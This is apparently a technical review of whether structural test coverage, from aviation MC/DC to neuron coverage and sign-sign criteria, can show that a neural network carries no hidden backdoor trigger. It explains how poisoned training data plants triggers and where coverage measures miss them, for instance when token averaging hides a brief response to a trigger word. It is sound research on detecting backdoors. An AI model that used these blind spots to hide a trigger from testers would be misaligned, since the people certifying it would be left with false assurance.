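# Neuron coverage and structural test criteria as evidence against hidden triggers in neural networks

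## What structural coverage shows in aviation software, and why it was carried over to neural networks

Structural coverage is the share of a program's parts that a test suite has exercised. The parts may be lines of code, branches, or individual conditions in a logical expression, and each coverage criterion defines what counts as exercising them. Developers of safety-critical airborne software have to measure structural coverage, partly to show that they tested thoroughly and partly to find code that doesn't correspond to any requirement. Since 2017, researchers have defined similar measures for neural networks.

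Someone who tampers with a neural network's training can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. A backdoor resembles unwanted code in ordinary software, and ordinary tests can miss it because they are unlikely to contain the trigger. If structural coverage helps to expose unwanted code in aviation software, a high score on the corresponding measure for a network might seem to be evidence that the network has no backdoor. Whether that follows depends on what coverage establishes in ordinary software and how much of the reasoning holds for a network.

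### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

Under DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, a safety assessment gives each piece of software a level from A to E according to how bad the effects of a failure would be, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The level determines how much structural coverage the tests must reach: statement coverage at level C, statement and decision coverage at level B, and both of these plus modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, explains these criteria under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B, whose coverage objectives DO-178C kept.

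Suppose that a program raises the spoilers on an aircraft's wings after landing whenever this expression is true:

(A or B) and (C or D)

A means that the left landing gear is carrying weight, and B means that the right one is. C means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, and D means that the pilot has selected reverse thrust. Each letter is a condition, which is a true-or-false expression with no logical operator, and the whole expression is a decision.

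Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. One test is enough in this example. When A and D are true and B and C are false, the decision is true and the program raises the spoilers. The criterion is weak because a programmer who typed "or" in place of "and" would get the same result on this test and the same coverage score.

Decision coverage requires the decision to be true in one test and false in another. A second test, with only D true, makes it false. But the two tests differ only in A, so a program that checked A and ignored the other three conditions would pass both.

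MC/DC adds that each condition must change the outcome on its own. For every condition there has to be a pair of tests in which that condition differs, the others stay the same, and the outcome changes. Five tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | D | Spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | false | true | yes |
| 2 | false | false | false | true | no |
| 3 | false | true | false | true | yes |
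| 4 | false | true | false | false | no |
| 5 | false | true | true | false | yes |

Each row after the first differs from the one above it in a single condition, and the outcome flips each time. Tests 1 and 2 show the effect of A, tests 2 and 3 the effect of B, tests 3 and 4 the effect of D, and tests 4 and 5 the effect of C. The program that checked only A would now fail at test 3.

Five is also the minimum, since MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions. Testing every combination would take 2ⁿ tests, which is 16 here but quickly becomes impractical. Hayhurst and colleagues report that the software of five airborne systems included two expressions with 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, while MC/DC needs as few as 37 tests. *Applicability of modified condition/decision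 coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) presented MC/DC as a compromise that keeps many of the benefits of testing every combination, while the number of tests grows only linearly with the number of conditions. In the spoiler example, it leaves eleven of the sixteen combinations untested.

### What developers use the score for

Developers who follow DO-178C write tests from the requirements, run the tests, and only then measure which parts of the code the tests reached. These tests can confirm that the software does what the requirements describe. They are much less likely to reveal an unintended function, meaning behaviour outside the requirements, because nobody had a reason to test for it.

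Coverage analysis is meant to fill that gap. DO-248A, a companion document that Hayhurst and colleagues quote at length, gives the reasoning. If the tests show that the software implements every intended function, and the coverage analysis shows that all existing code is reachable and adequately tested, the two together provide "a greater level of confidence that there are no unintended functions". According to a note to the passage, code counts as exercised only if someone has run it and compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it.

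When some code remains unexercised, the standard gives four possible causes:

- The tests are incomplete, so a requirement exists but no test checks this part of it.
- The requirements are inadequate, and the code does something useful that nobody wrote down.
- The code is dead: a design error left it in the program, and no requirement accounts for it.
- The code is deactivated, which means that the developers deliberately left it unused in this configuration.

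Engineers have to find out which of these applies, and in doing so they may discover an unintended function. DO-248A rejects what it calls structural testing, the quicker method of reading the code and writing a test that reaches the uncovered part to get a full score. Tests written from the code cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, and testers who work this way tend to accept whatever the code outputs as correct. Hayhurst and colleagues add that structural testing gives no assurance against unintended functions.

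In one of their examples, the requirement is A and (B xor C), where "xor" means that exactly one of the two is true, but the programmer has typed B and (B xor C) by mistake. Four tests written from the requirements all pass, yet coverage analysis shows that they have not fully exercised the xor. An engineer who returns to the requirement for another test might try A true, B false and C true. The program gives "false" where the requirement gives "true", which exposes the mistake. An engineer who took the expected answer from the code would write down "false" for the same input, and the test would pass.

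### A secret branch in ordinary code

The same procedure works against deliberately planted code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017), the paper that introduced neuron coverage, gives the example of a program that misbehaves only if its input is 0xdeadbeef, a number in base-16 notation. A random 32-bit input has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching this value. Tests written from the requirements will almost certainly miss it too.

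Coverage analysis still exposes the branch. The tests never run the statements inside it, so even statement coverage stays below 100% until someone investigates. That engineer will find code that no requirement explains, next to the comparison that reveals the secret value. A more complex condition would not help hide the branch. If the bad behaviour depended on three separate things being true at once, MC/DC would require a test in which all three are true.

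This success depends on how people use the coverage score. A tool that generates inputs to raise coverage could take the value 0xdeadbeef from the comparison in the code, run the secret branch and report 100% coverage. If nobody then checks the output against a requirement, the branch stays in the program and the coverage report no longer shows the gap that would have exposed it.

It also depends on the unwanted behaviour having its own part of the program, one that the criterion counts. Suppose the programmer had stored the spoiler rule as a table of sixteen yes-or-no entries, one for each combination of A, B, C and D. The logic would then be a single statement that looks up an entry, and any test would run it. Someone could tamper with one of the eleven entries that the five tests never read, and statement coverage would still be complete.

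Hayhurst and colleagues address a similar loophole in their tutorial. Some developers argued that operations on the individual bits of a number are merely arithmetic, and so exempt from MC/DC. They reply that developers could then avoid the criterion entirely by writing all their logic as bit operations, which would defeat its purpose. Compilers create a milder version of the problem. The tutorial cites an estimate by the software-testing author Boris Beizer that a test suite running every statement of the source code may run 75% or less of the compiled machine instructions.

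### Neural networks, backdoors and triggers

A neural network is like the spoiler table in this respect: the program is short and general, and the behaviour lies in stored numbers. The basic unit is the neuron. It takes in several numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The neuron's output, called its activation, is then

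*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*).

Neurons form layers. In a network that recognises road signs, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for every type of sign. Developers collect many pictures with the correct labels, and a training algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the weights little by little so that the network makes fewer errors on them. Large networks have millions of weights or far more, and people usually cannot tell what a weight is for by looking at it.

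Now suppose an attacker slips pictures into the training set that show stop signs with a small yellow square stuck on them, each labelled "speed limit". The training algorithm fits the network to these pictures as it does to the others. If the attack works, the network still recognises a normal stop sign but classifies one with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and the yellow square is its trigger. Pictures with the square are called triggered inputs, and the rest are ordinary inputs. The developers won't discover the backdoor by testing ordinary inputs, however many they use.

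The backdoor has the same effect as the 0xdeadbeef branch, but no line of the program checks for a yellow square. The code multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU in the same way for every picture, so processing a single picture can execute every line.

Pei and colleagues measured how badly this affects code coverage. They ran each of fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, on ten randomly chosen test inputs. They recorded the share of lines of Python code that ran and the neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold on at least one input.

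| Dataset | Line coverage | Neuron coverage (range over three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Driving (frames of road video) | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Contagio/VirusTotal (PDF files) | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Drebin (Android apps) | 100% | 10–28.6% |

In the table, line coverage reaches its maximum after ten inputs, so it cannot distinguish a thorough test suite from a careless one. Pei and colleagues also conclude that neuron coverage is a much better measure of thoroughness, but the table does not fully support this. The low percentages show that neuron coverage has room to rise, but they depend on the threshold, which was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also do not show whether a test suite with higher neuron coverage finds more faults.

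Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from the aviation industry, agree in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the classical code coverage measures lose their power to discriminate on networks, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and one test case can give 100% coverage. Neuron coverage gets around this by counting a neuron as covered only if its output exceeds a threshold, rather than whenever it is computed.

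The argument for applying coverage to neural networks is an analogy between neurons and program statements. Each neuron transforms the outputs of earlier neurons and passes the result on, as a statement does with the results of earlier statements. A network has no explicit branches, but a neuron whose output is zero has no influence on the neurons after it, much as a branch the program does not take has no influence on the result. On this view, a neuron that no test activates is like a line that no test runs, and some untested behaviour may depend on it. Later researchers refined the idea, for instance by dividing each neuron's range of activations into sections, or by treating a neuron's sign as MC/DC treats a condition.

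Pei and colleagues illustrate the danger with a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars. One of its neurons responds to noses and another to the colour red. If the network mistook a face with a red nose for a car, ordinary testing would rarely reveal the error, because few test sets include such faces. The example is a good counterpart to 0xdeadbeef, except that the error depends on two neurons being active together, while neuron coverage counts each neuron separately.

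### Certification guidance as of December 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in aviation in March 2024. To confirm that they have finished verifying a trained model, developers must show that their tests cover its requirements and its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Performance tests must include all pairs of the parameters that describe this domain. EASA says that these checks support confidence in the absence of unintended behaviour, which is the purpose of structural coverage in DO-178C, but none of them measures neuron coverage. The software that runs the network still needs the usual code coverage, because it falls under the ordinary guidance for airborne software. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) tries out a method for showing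 coverage of the domain on VerticalCAS, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions.

The successors to this guidance were still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. A conference paper by EASA (2026) lists a third issue of the concept paper, which the agency proposed in June 2026, and a set of detailed specifications, proposed in November 2025. The joint industry standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, had been due in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft due on 31 December. According to the slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will apply only up to level C and will leave out information security, which includes backdoors planted by an attacker. At level C, ordinary software needs only statement coverage, the criterion that means least for a network. The US Federal Aviation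 Administration decides case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its agreement with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a network that recommends cruising altitudes. That network is at level D, where even ordinary code has no structural coverage objective.

### The claim to be tested

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage for finding wrong answers on rare inputs. They ran one experiment on corrupted training data, relabelling 30% of the handwritten 9s as 1s and then identifying 95.6% of the corrupted samples. But they did this by comparing the network with another trained on clean data, and the relabelled digits carried no trigger. Extending neuron coverage to backdoors therefore requires a further inference, by analogy with DO-178C, that if a network answers every test correctly in a suite with high structural coverage, this is evidence that it has no hidden trigger.

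An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. In the 0xdeadbeef example, full coverage is strong evidence that there is no secret branch, because tests written from the requirements can reach full coverage without the branch but will almost never reach it if the branch is there. A high coverage score for a neural network would be evidence against a backdoor in the same way only if the backdoor made a high score harder to reach with ordinary inputs, or made the network fail some of the tests that produce the score.

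## Criteria that count individual neurons

The earliest coverage criteria for neural networks measure each neuron separately. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) extended the neuron coverage of Pei and colleagues with finer criteria that also record how strongly each neuron responds. All of these criteria depend on settings that the tester chooses, and these can move the score from almost nothing to 100%.

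### Five definitions

In the formulas below, *T* is the test suite, *N* is the set of neurons, |*N*| is the number of neurons, and *a*(*x*, *n*) is the activation of neuron *n* on test input *x*.

Neuron coverage (NC) depends on a threshold *t*:

NC = (number of neurons *n* with *a*(*x*, *n*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*) / |*N*|

Pei and colleagues expected each neuron to respond to its own feature of the input, so that the number of activated neurons would indicate how many of the network's learned rules the tests had used. They checked this on LeNet-5, a network of 268 neurons that recognises handwritten digits. Each picture activated about 84 neurons. On average, two pictures of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, and two pictures of different digits shared 45.9. Different digits therefore use partly different neurons, although more than half of the active ones overlap.

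Ma and colleagues ran the training data through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest activations, lowₙ and highₙ. Most ordinary inputs should produce activations within this range, but Ma and colleagues expected to find faults both inside and outside it, so they defined criteria for each.

*k*-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) measures how thoroughly the tests explore the inside. It divides the range of each neuron into *k* equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test hits:

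KMNC = (total number of sections hit, over all neurons) / (*k* × |*N*|)

Two other criteria deal with the outside. Let *U* be the number of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and *L* the number that some test pushes below lowₙ. Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) counts both, while strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) counts only the upper end, because earlier research had suggested that very active neurons carry useful learned patterns:

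NBC = (*U* + *L*) / (2 × |*N*|)

SNAC = *U* / |*N*|

Top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC) compares neurons within a layer. Its *k* has nothing to do with the *k* in KMNC. The idea is that the most active neurons in a layer characterise what the layer does with an input, so a thorough test suite should bring many different neurons to the top:

TKNC = (number of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer on some *x* in *T*) / |*N*|

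### One neuron, five tests

Suppose that a layer consists of three ReLU neurons, A, B and C, and that A ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data. Five tests produce these activations:

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 |

The scores for neuron A alone are as follows. A network's score is the average of such scores over all its neurons.

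| Criterion | Score for A | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NC, *t* = 0 | 1 | Tests 2 to 5 all exceed 0 |
| NC, *t* = 5 | 0 | No test exceeds 5 |
| KMNC, *k* = 4 | 2/4 | Tests 1 and 2 hit the section from 0 to 1, tests 3 and 4 the section from 1 to 2 |
| NBC | 1/2 | Test 5 exceeds 4, but no test goes below 0 |
| SNAC | 1 | Test 5 exceeds 4 |
| TKNC, *k* = 1 | 0 | B is more active than A on every test |
| TKNC, *k* = 2 | 1 | A comes second in tests 2 to 5 |

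With a threshold of 0, NC is complete for this neuron after test 2, and later values of A cannot change it. KMNC still shows that the upper half of the range is untested. NBC can never exceed 1/2 for this neuron, because a ReLU neuron cannot output less than 0 and A already reached 0 on the training data. Ma and colleagues give this property of ReLU as a likely reason why SNAC was higher than NBC in most of their measurements.

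Apart from TKNC, these criteria measure A independently of B and C, so they miss what neuron coverage misses in the red-nose example.

### Settings that move the score

The threshold has the most visible effect. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) measured the coverage of standard test sets on several networks. On LeNet-1, a smaller digit recogniser, NC fell from 100% at a threshold of 0 to 23.81% at 0.75. On ResNet20, which classifies small photographs, NC was 99.16% at 0.5 and 13.99% at 0.75.

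These thresholds often apply to scaled activations. When Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with code coverage, they rescaled each layer whose values lay in a different range from the final layer's, setting its least active neuron to 0 and its most active to 1 on each input. In the example above, neuron A would get 0.8 in both test 2 and test 5, although its actual activations were 0.4 and 4.6. In test 4, its activation of 1.9 would become 0.5. At a threshold of 0.75, A would therefore be covered by test 2 but not by test 4, where it responded much more strongly.

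Ma and colleagues criticised this inconsistency and the use of one threshold for all neurons, since a neuron whose activations are always small may never reach it. Giving every neuron its own range avoids both problems but makes the score depend on *k* and on the data used to set the range.

The effect of *k* is partly arithmetic. Each test gives a neuron one activation, which hits at most one section, so 5,000 tests can hit at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections. Ma and colleagues used these numbers for two large photograph classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, so the KMNC scores of 13.5% and 22.8% could not have exceeded 50%, whatever the photographs showed. With *k* = 1,000, the same photographs gave scores of 32.2% and 43.0%.

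The size of the reference data affects the boundary criteria in a similar way. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. If both come from the same source, each of the 70,000 is about equally likely to produce a neuron's highest activation, so a test picture should produce it for about one neuron in seven, or 14.3%. The SNAC scores that Ma and colleagues report for the ordinary test pictures are close to this, at 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5. A larger test suite or a smaller reference set would raise the score even if none of the inputs were unusual.

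Boundary scores can differ widely between studies even with the same data. On LeNet-1, Ma and colleagues report an NBC of 43.3%, which dropped to 8.7% when they widened each neuron's range by one standard deviation at both ends. Usman and colleagues report 0.87% for the same architecture, also with ranges from the MNIST training set. They attribute their low boundary scores to the similarity between test and training images, but the earlier experiment had that similarity too. The trained weights or the details of the computation must account for the difference, so boundary scores from different studies are not comparable.

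If an attacker has put triggered inputs into the training set and testers use that set to determine each neuron's activation range, the ranges will include the activations the trigger caused. A triggered input may then stay within those ranges and so not add to NBC or SNAC coverage.

### What counts as a neuron

It is less obvious what counts as a neuron in a convolutional network, the usual type for images, than in the small networks of textbook diagrams. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture, and the results from one filter form a channel. The first layer of VGG-19 has 64 filters and produces about 3.2 million numbers for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Yet Ma and colleagues list 16,168 neurons for the entire network, which fits only if each channel counts as one neuron. Counting this way requires reducing the many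 values in each channel to a single activation.

Language models raise the same problem. Most of them are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate set of activations for every token. Each block of a transformer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, count the outputs of both parts as neurons, along with the intermediate values inside the feed-forward network and the attention results before their final combination. They average each neuron's activations over all the tokens in the text. They say this reduces noise, keeps the computation manageable and works for different kinds of transformer.

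Averaging can also hide a brief response. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6.4 on one token and 0 on the other 127. Its average is 0.05, which is below every threshold Ren and colleagues use. If that one token were a trigger word, the neuron would respond strongly to it and still count as uncovered.

*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite rule in one of its criteria, counting a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any step while the model generates its answer. This rule would register a brief response, but it is also easy to satisfy. On the language model LLaMA2-7B, suites of 1,000 prompts scored between 90.8% and 99.6%, depending on how many categories of question they started from.

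Ren and colleagues' broad definition also weakens the analogy between an inactive neuron and a branch that the program does not take. Of the four kinds of value they count, only the intermediate ones in the feed-forward network have gone through an activation function. The others can be negative, and a value of −3 can affect later layers as much as a value of 3, so a neuron of this kind can fall below the threshold without being switched off.

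### How quickly the coarse criteria fill up

At a low threshold, a few inputs may be enough for full neuron coverage. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached 100% on LeNet-1 with two inputs at a threshold of 0. The inputs came from the search program of Pei and colleagues, which alters pictures to activate new neurons and make similar networks disagree. But Sekhon and Fleming attribute the result to the network itself, because most inputs activate all its neurons anyway.

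Pei and colleagues had already shown that their search could reach 100% neuron coverage on each of their fifteen networks in less than 200 seconds on a laptop, starting from between 6 and 35 ordinary inputs. For the image networks, they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

Coverage also stops rising early on ordinary test sets. Usman and colleagues found that the first 10% of the MNIST test set brought NC and TKNC on LeNet-5 to their highest values. In another experiment, on a different digit recogniser, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% NC at a threshold of 0, as did 800 images of all ten digits.

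Ren and colleagues found similar saturation in language models. They took 5,000 ordinary test texts for each task, with equal numbers from each class, and measured the following average coverage on classification tasks:

| Criterion | Llama-2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, *t* = 0.25 | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| NC, *t* = 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| NC, *t* = 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |
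| KMNC, *k* = 10 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| KMNC, *k* = 100 | 87.5% | 93.0% | 87.3% |
| NBC | 45.0% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| SNAC | 45.1% | 49.9% | 49.8% |

Ren and colleagues kept only the texts that the models classified correctly. One can therefore easily assemble a suite in which every test passes and several coverage scores are close to 100%. The suite does not have to be varied. With 2,500 texts from a single class, BERT reached an NC of 99.9% at a threshold of 0.25.

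A tester can always bring scores below the maximum by raising the threshold or *k*, as the table shows. But the definitions don't specify which setting corresponds to adequate testing. A higher score at a strict setting is useful only if tests that score higher also find more faults, which is a separate empirical question.

### Uncovered neurons in networks without a backdoor

Coverage gaps can lead engineers to unwanted code in aviation software, but neural networks commonly have such gaps even when nobody has planted a trigger.

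Usman and colleagues measured NC on complete standard test sets at a threshold of 0, the most lenient setting. LeNet-4 reached 90.58% (125 of 138 neurons) after 10,000 pictures. TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line, reached 67.65% (23 of 34 neurons) after 7,386 pictures. Neither network contained a deliberate fault. Usman and colleagues suggest that the simulated runway pictures may not have tested TinyTaxiNet sufficiently, but the score alone is not enough to confirm this.

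Some neurons are silent because training has disabled them. The training algorithm changes a weight according to how a small adjustment would affect the network's errors. If a ReLU neuron outputs 0 on all the training data, small adjustments to its incoming weights usually don't affect the errors, so the algorithm doesn't change them and the neuron rarely recovers. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) describes this process and calls a neuron dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays inactive.

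Such neurons may just be spare capacity. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer that stopped using about 30% of its hidden neurons early in training. The researchers could disable all of them for the remaining 90% of training. When they disabled the same share at random, performance collapsed.

Large language models can have many silent neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, a family of models that use ReLU. In the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the feed-forward neurons in some layers never activated. These layers were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues could not tell whether the silent neurons were incapable of activating or responded only to patterns too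 rare to appear in the sample.

The second possibility is realistic because many of the neurons that did activate were highly specialised. In the largest model, Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons that responded to only a few tokens, mostly variants of one word. One responded to "weather" with or without a capital letter. Most test suites would not activate a neuron that responds only to an uncommon but harmless word, or one that responds only to an attacker's trigger word.

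According to Usman and colleagues, when no test covers a neuron, either the network does not need it or the test set has not tested it properly. An engineer can read an unexecuted line of code to see what it does, but can inspect only a list of weights for an uncovered neuron. TinyTaxiNet had eleven uncovered neurons without any tampering, so a twelfth that belonged to a backdoor would not have stood out.

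## Criteria modelled on MC/DC, and criteria for combinations and paths

A criterion that measures each neuron separately cannot show whether any test combined two features, such as a nose and the colour red. Several later criteria measure relations between neurons. Some are modelled on MC/DC and measure whether the tests show one neuron affecting another, while others count combinations of active neurons or paths through the network.

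### Four criteria for pairs of neurons

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sun, Huang and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Because later layers are thought to represent more complex features than earlier ones, tests should exercise the effect of simple features on complex ones, as well as each feature by itself.

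In code, a condition changes when it goes from true to false or back. Sun and colleagues define two kinds of change for a neuron. Both are changes in *u*, the number the neuron computes before it applies the ReLU.

- In a sign change, *u* moves from zero or above to below zero, or the reverse. The sign is +1 if the ReLU leaves *u* as it is and −1 if the ReLU replaces it by zero, so a *u* of exactly zero counts as positive.
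- In a value change, *u* changes by an amount that the tester considers significant, such as a factor of two.

Two choices for the earlier neuron and two for the later one give four criteria. Two tests cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers under these conditions:

| Criterion | Earlier neuron | Other neurons in its layer | Later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
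| Sign-value (SV) | changes sign | keep their signs | changes value but not sign |
| Value-sign (VS) | changes value but not sign | keep their signs | changes sign |
| Value-value (VV) | changes value but not sign | keep their signs | changes value but not sign |

SS is the closest to MC/DC. Written out for neuron *i* in one layer, neuron *j* in the next, and tests *x*₁ and *x*₂, its conditions are:

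1. sign(*i*, *x*₁) ≠ sign(*i*, *x*₂)
2. sign(*h*, *x*₁) = sign(*h*, *x*₂) for every other neuron *h* in the layer of *i*
3. sign(*j*, *x*₁) ≠ sign(*j*, *x*₂)

The SS score is the share of all such neuron pairs for which the suite contains two tests that cover the pair. Complete SS coverage guarantees that every hidden neuron is on in at least one test, so it is at least as demanding as neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. There are also far more pairs to cover than neurons. The largest digit recogniser that Sun and colleagues tested has 378 hidden neurons, but 22,852 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers.

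### One pair covered by hand

Sun and colleagues illustrate SS with a small network that has two inputs, *p* and *q*. Three of its neurons, here called A, B and C, form the first hidden layer, and P is a neuron in the second. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the activations of the first three, the values before the ReLU are:

- A: 4*p* + *q*
- B: −2*q*
- C: −*p* + *q*
- P: 2*a* − 7*b* + *c*

Two tests give these values:

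| Test | A | B | C | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2: *p* = 0, *q* = −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 |

A changes from positive to negative. B counts as positive in both tests and C is negative in both. P changes from positive to negative, so the two tests cover the pair (A, P).

However, A did not cause the change. If A had switched off and B had stayed at 0, P would have been 0, which still counts as positive. If B had risen to 2 and A had stayed at 0.4, P would have fallen to −13.2. The increase in B was enough to flip P's sign, but SS does not count this increase because B kept its own sign.

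This does not depend on counting zero as positive. Suppose P has an added constant of 0.5 and the first test uses *q* = −0.01 instead of 0. P then goes from 1.14 to −13.5. Switching off A alone would leave P at 0.36, and changing B alone would still make it negative.

### Where the analogy with MC/DC breaks down

In the spoiler example, the decision depends only on whether each condition, such as "the left landing gear is carrying weight", is true or false. Two tests that agree on the other three conditions therefore hold everything else fixed. A neuron passes on a number, and its sign is only part of that information. SS holds the other neurons' signs fixed but lets their values change, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one neuron as MC/DC isolates the effect of one condition.

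The VS criterion exists because a neuron can change sign even when no neuron in the layer before it does. In the same small network, changing the inputs from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1) leaves the signs of A, B and C unchanged, but the value of another neuron in the second layer drops from 8 to −0.5. In code, a decision's outcome cannot change unless the outcome of at least one of its conditions changes.

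The other difference is that an engineer can check the result in every row of an MC/DC test table, because the requirement for the spoilers determines whether they should rise for each combination of conditions. No requirement determines whether P should be on when A is off, so covering the pair (A, P) shows that P changed along with A, but not whether it should have. Testers can check only the network's final output, and the definition of SS doesn't involve even that. Sun and colleagues note that their criteria do not consider the expected outputs.

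An uncovered pair is also as hard to interpret as an uncovered neuron, because covering it might require an unusual input or might be impossible. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that tests rarely cover all pairs in practice.

### Generating tests with a solver

Random inputs seldom meet the conditions for SS, so Sun and colleagues construct inputs for the purpose. One of their methods uses the activation pattern, the list of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero, and every value in the network is a linear function of the input. A linear programming solver, which finds the best solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities, can then search for a suitable input:

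1. Run an existing picture through the network and record its activation pattern.
2. Require the chosen neuron and the later neuron to change sign, while the rest of the chosen neuron's layer and all earlier layers keep their signs.
3. Let the solver find the picture that meets these requirements with the smallest change to any pixel.
4. Compare the network's label for the new picture with its label for the original.

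If two nearly identical pictures get different labels, the new one is an adversarial example, and Sun and colleagues count it as a fault found by their tests. With this comparison, people don't have to label thousands of generated pictures, but it assumes that a small change to the pixels should never change the label.

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) combines the solver with ordinary test runs. "Concolic" blends "concrete", for running the network on actual inputs, and "symbolic", for solving equations. The tool first runs the existing tests to find a picture for which some neuron's *u* is close to zero, since a small change to that picture may flip the neuron. It then passes the picture to the solver.

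A failed search does not prove that a pair is impossible to cover. SS allows the earlier layers to change in any way, while the solver keeps them in one pattern, so an input with a different pattern might still cover the pair.

### What the experiments found

Sun and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, with three to five hidden layers and between 152 and 378 hidden neurons. Each network classified at least 97% of the validation pictures correctly. Tests generated with the solver gave these results:

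| Criterion | Coverage over the ten networks | Adversarial examples among the test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7–100% | 5.8–18.9% |
| SV | 98.3–100% | 2.4–6.7% |
| VS | 99.1–100% | 5.0–15.8% |
| VV | 93.9–100% | 4.5–21.1% |

High VS and VV scores are easier to reach than they appear from the definitions. To save time, Sun and colleagues did not specify how much the earlier neuron's value had to change. Two tests that change the sign of a later neuron, but of no neuron in the layer before it, could then cover the later neuron's pairs with every neuron in that layer at once.

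The near-complete SS scores in the table required artificially altered pictures. With the 10,000 ordinary MNIST validation pictures, SS rose steadily as Sun and colleagues added more of the ten digits, but never exceeded about 30%. Neuron coverage exceeded 90% with pictures of zeros alone, so SS is better at distinguishing a varied test suite from a narrow one.

The share of generated tests that are adversarial depends heavily on how the tests are made. For larger networks, Sun and colleagues replaced the solver with a gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most affects the network's output. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this gave SS coverage above 90%, and on average 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial. When the concolic tool of Sun, Wu and colleagues generated tests for SS on CIFAR-10, only 0.36% were adversarial. The gradient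 search starts from the fast gradient sign method, a standard technique for producing adversarial examples, which probably explains much of the gap. A high share of adversarial tests is therefore weak evidence that the criterion itself helps testers find faults.

Another experiment compared two convolutional networks that recognise digits, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. For one pair of channels, SS coverage was 99.7% in the large network and 100% in the small one. The small network was less reliable despite its slightly higher coverage, with a 7.6% share of adversarial examples compared with 1.6% for the large network. Sun and colleagues use both measures, regarding a network as robust if coverage is high and the tests reveal few adversarial examples.

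SS also takes longer to satisfy as networks grow. In the small digit recognisers, each call to the solver took less than a second. Berthier, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*, applied the concolic tool to a medium-sized network that classifies pictures of clothing. Each problem given to the solver typically had more than 100,000 constraints, and ten attempts took up to 15 minutes. Those attempts raised SS coverage from zero to 0.0034%. At that rate, full coverage would take about 290,000 attempts, or up to 300 days. A relaxed version reached 1.37% in ten attempts, but it allows a tenth of the earlier layer's neurons to change sign together instead of requiring one to change alone.

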